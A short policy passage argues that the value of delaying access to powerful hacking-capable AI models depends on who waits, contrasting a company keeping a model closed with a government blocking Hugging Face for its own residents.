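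The value of a delay in preventing misuse depends on who has to wait. If an American company keeps a powerful hacking model closed, attackers everywhere may wait months for an open equivalent, and AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. A government that blocks Hugging Face delays only its own residents. Attackers abroad can still download a new open model on the day of its release, and they may get it before defenders inside the country do.
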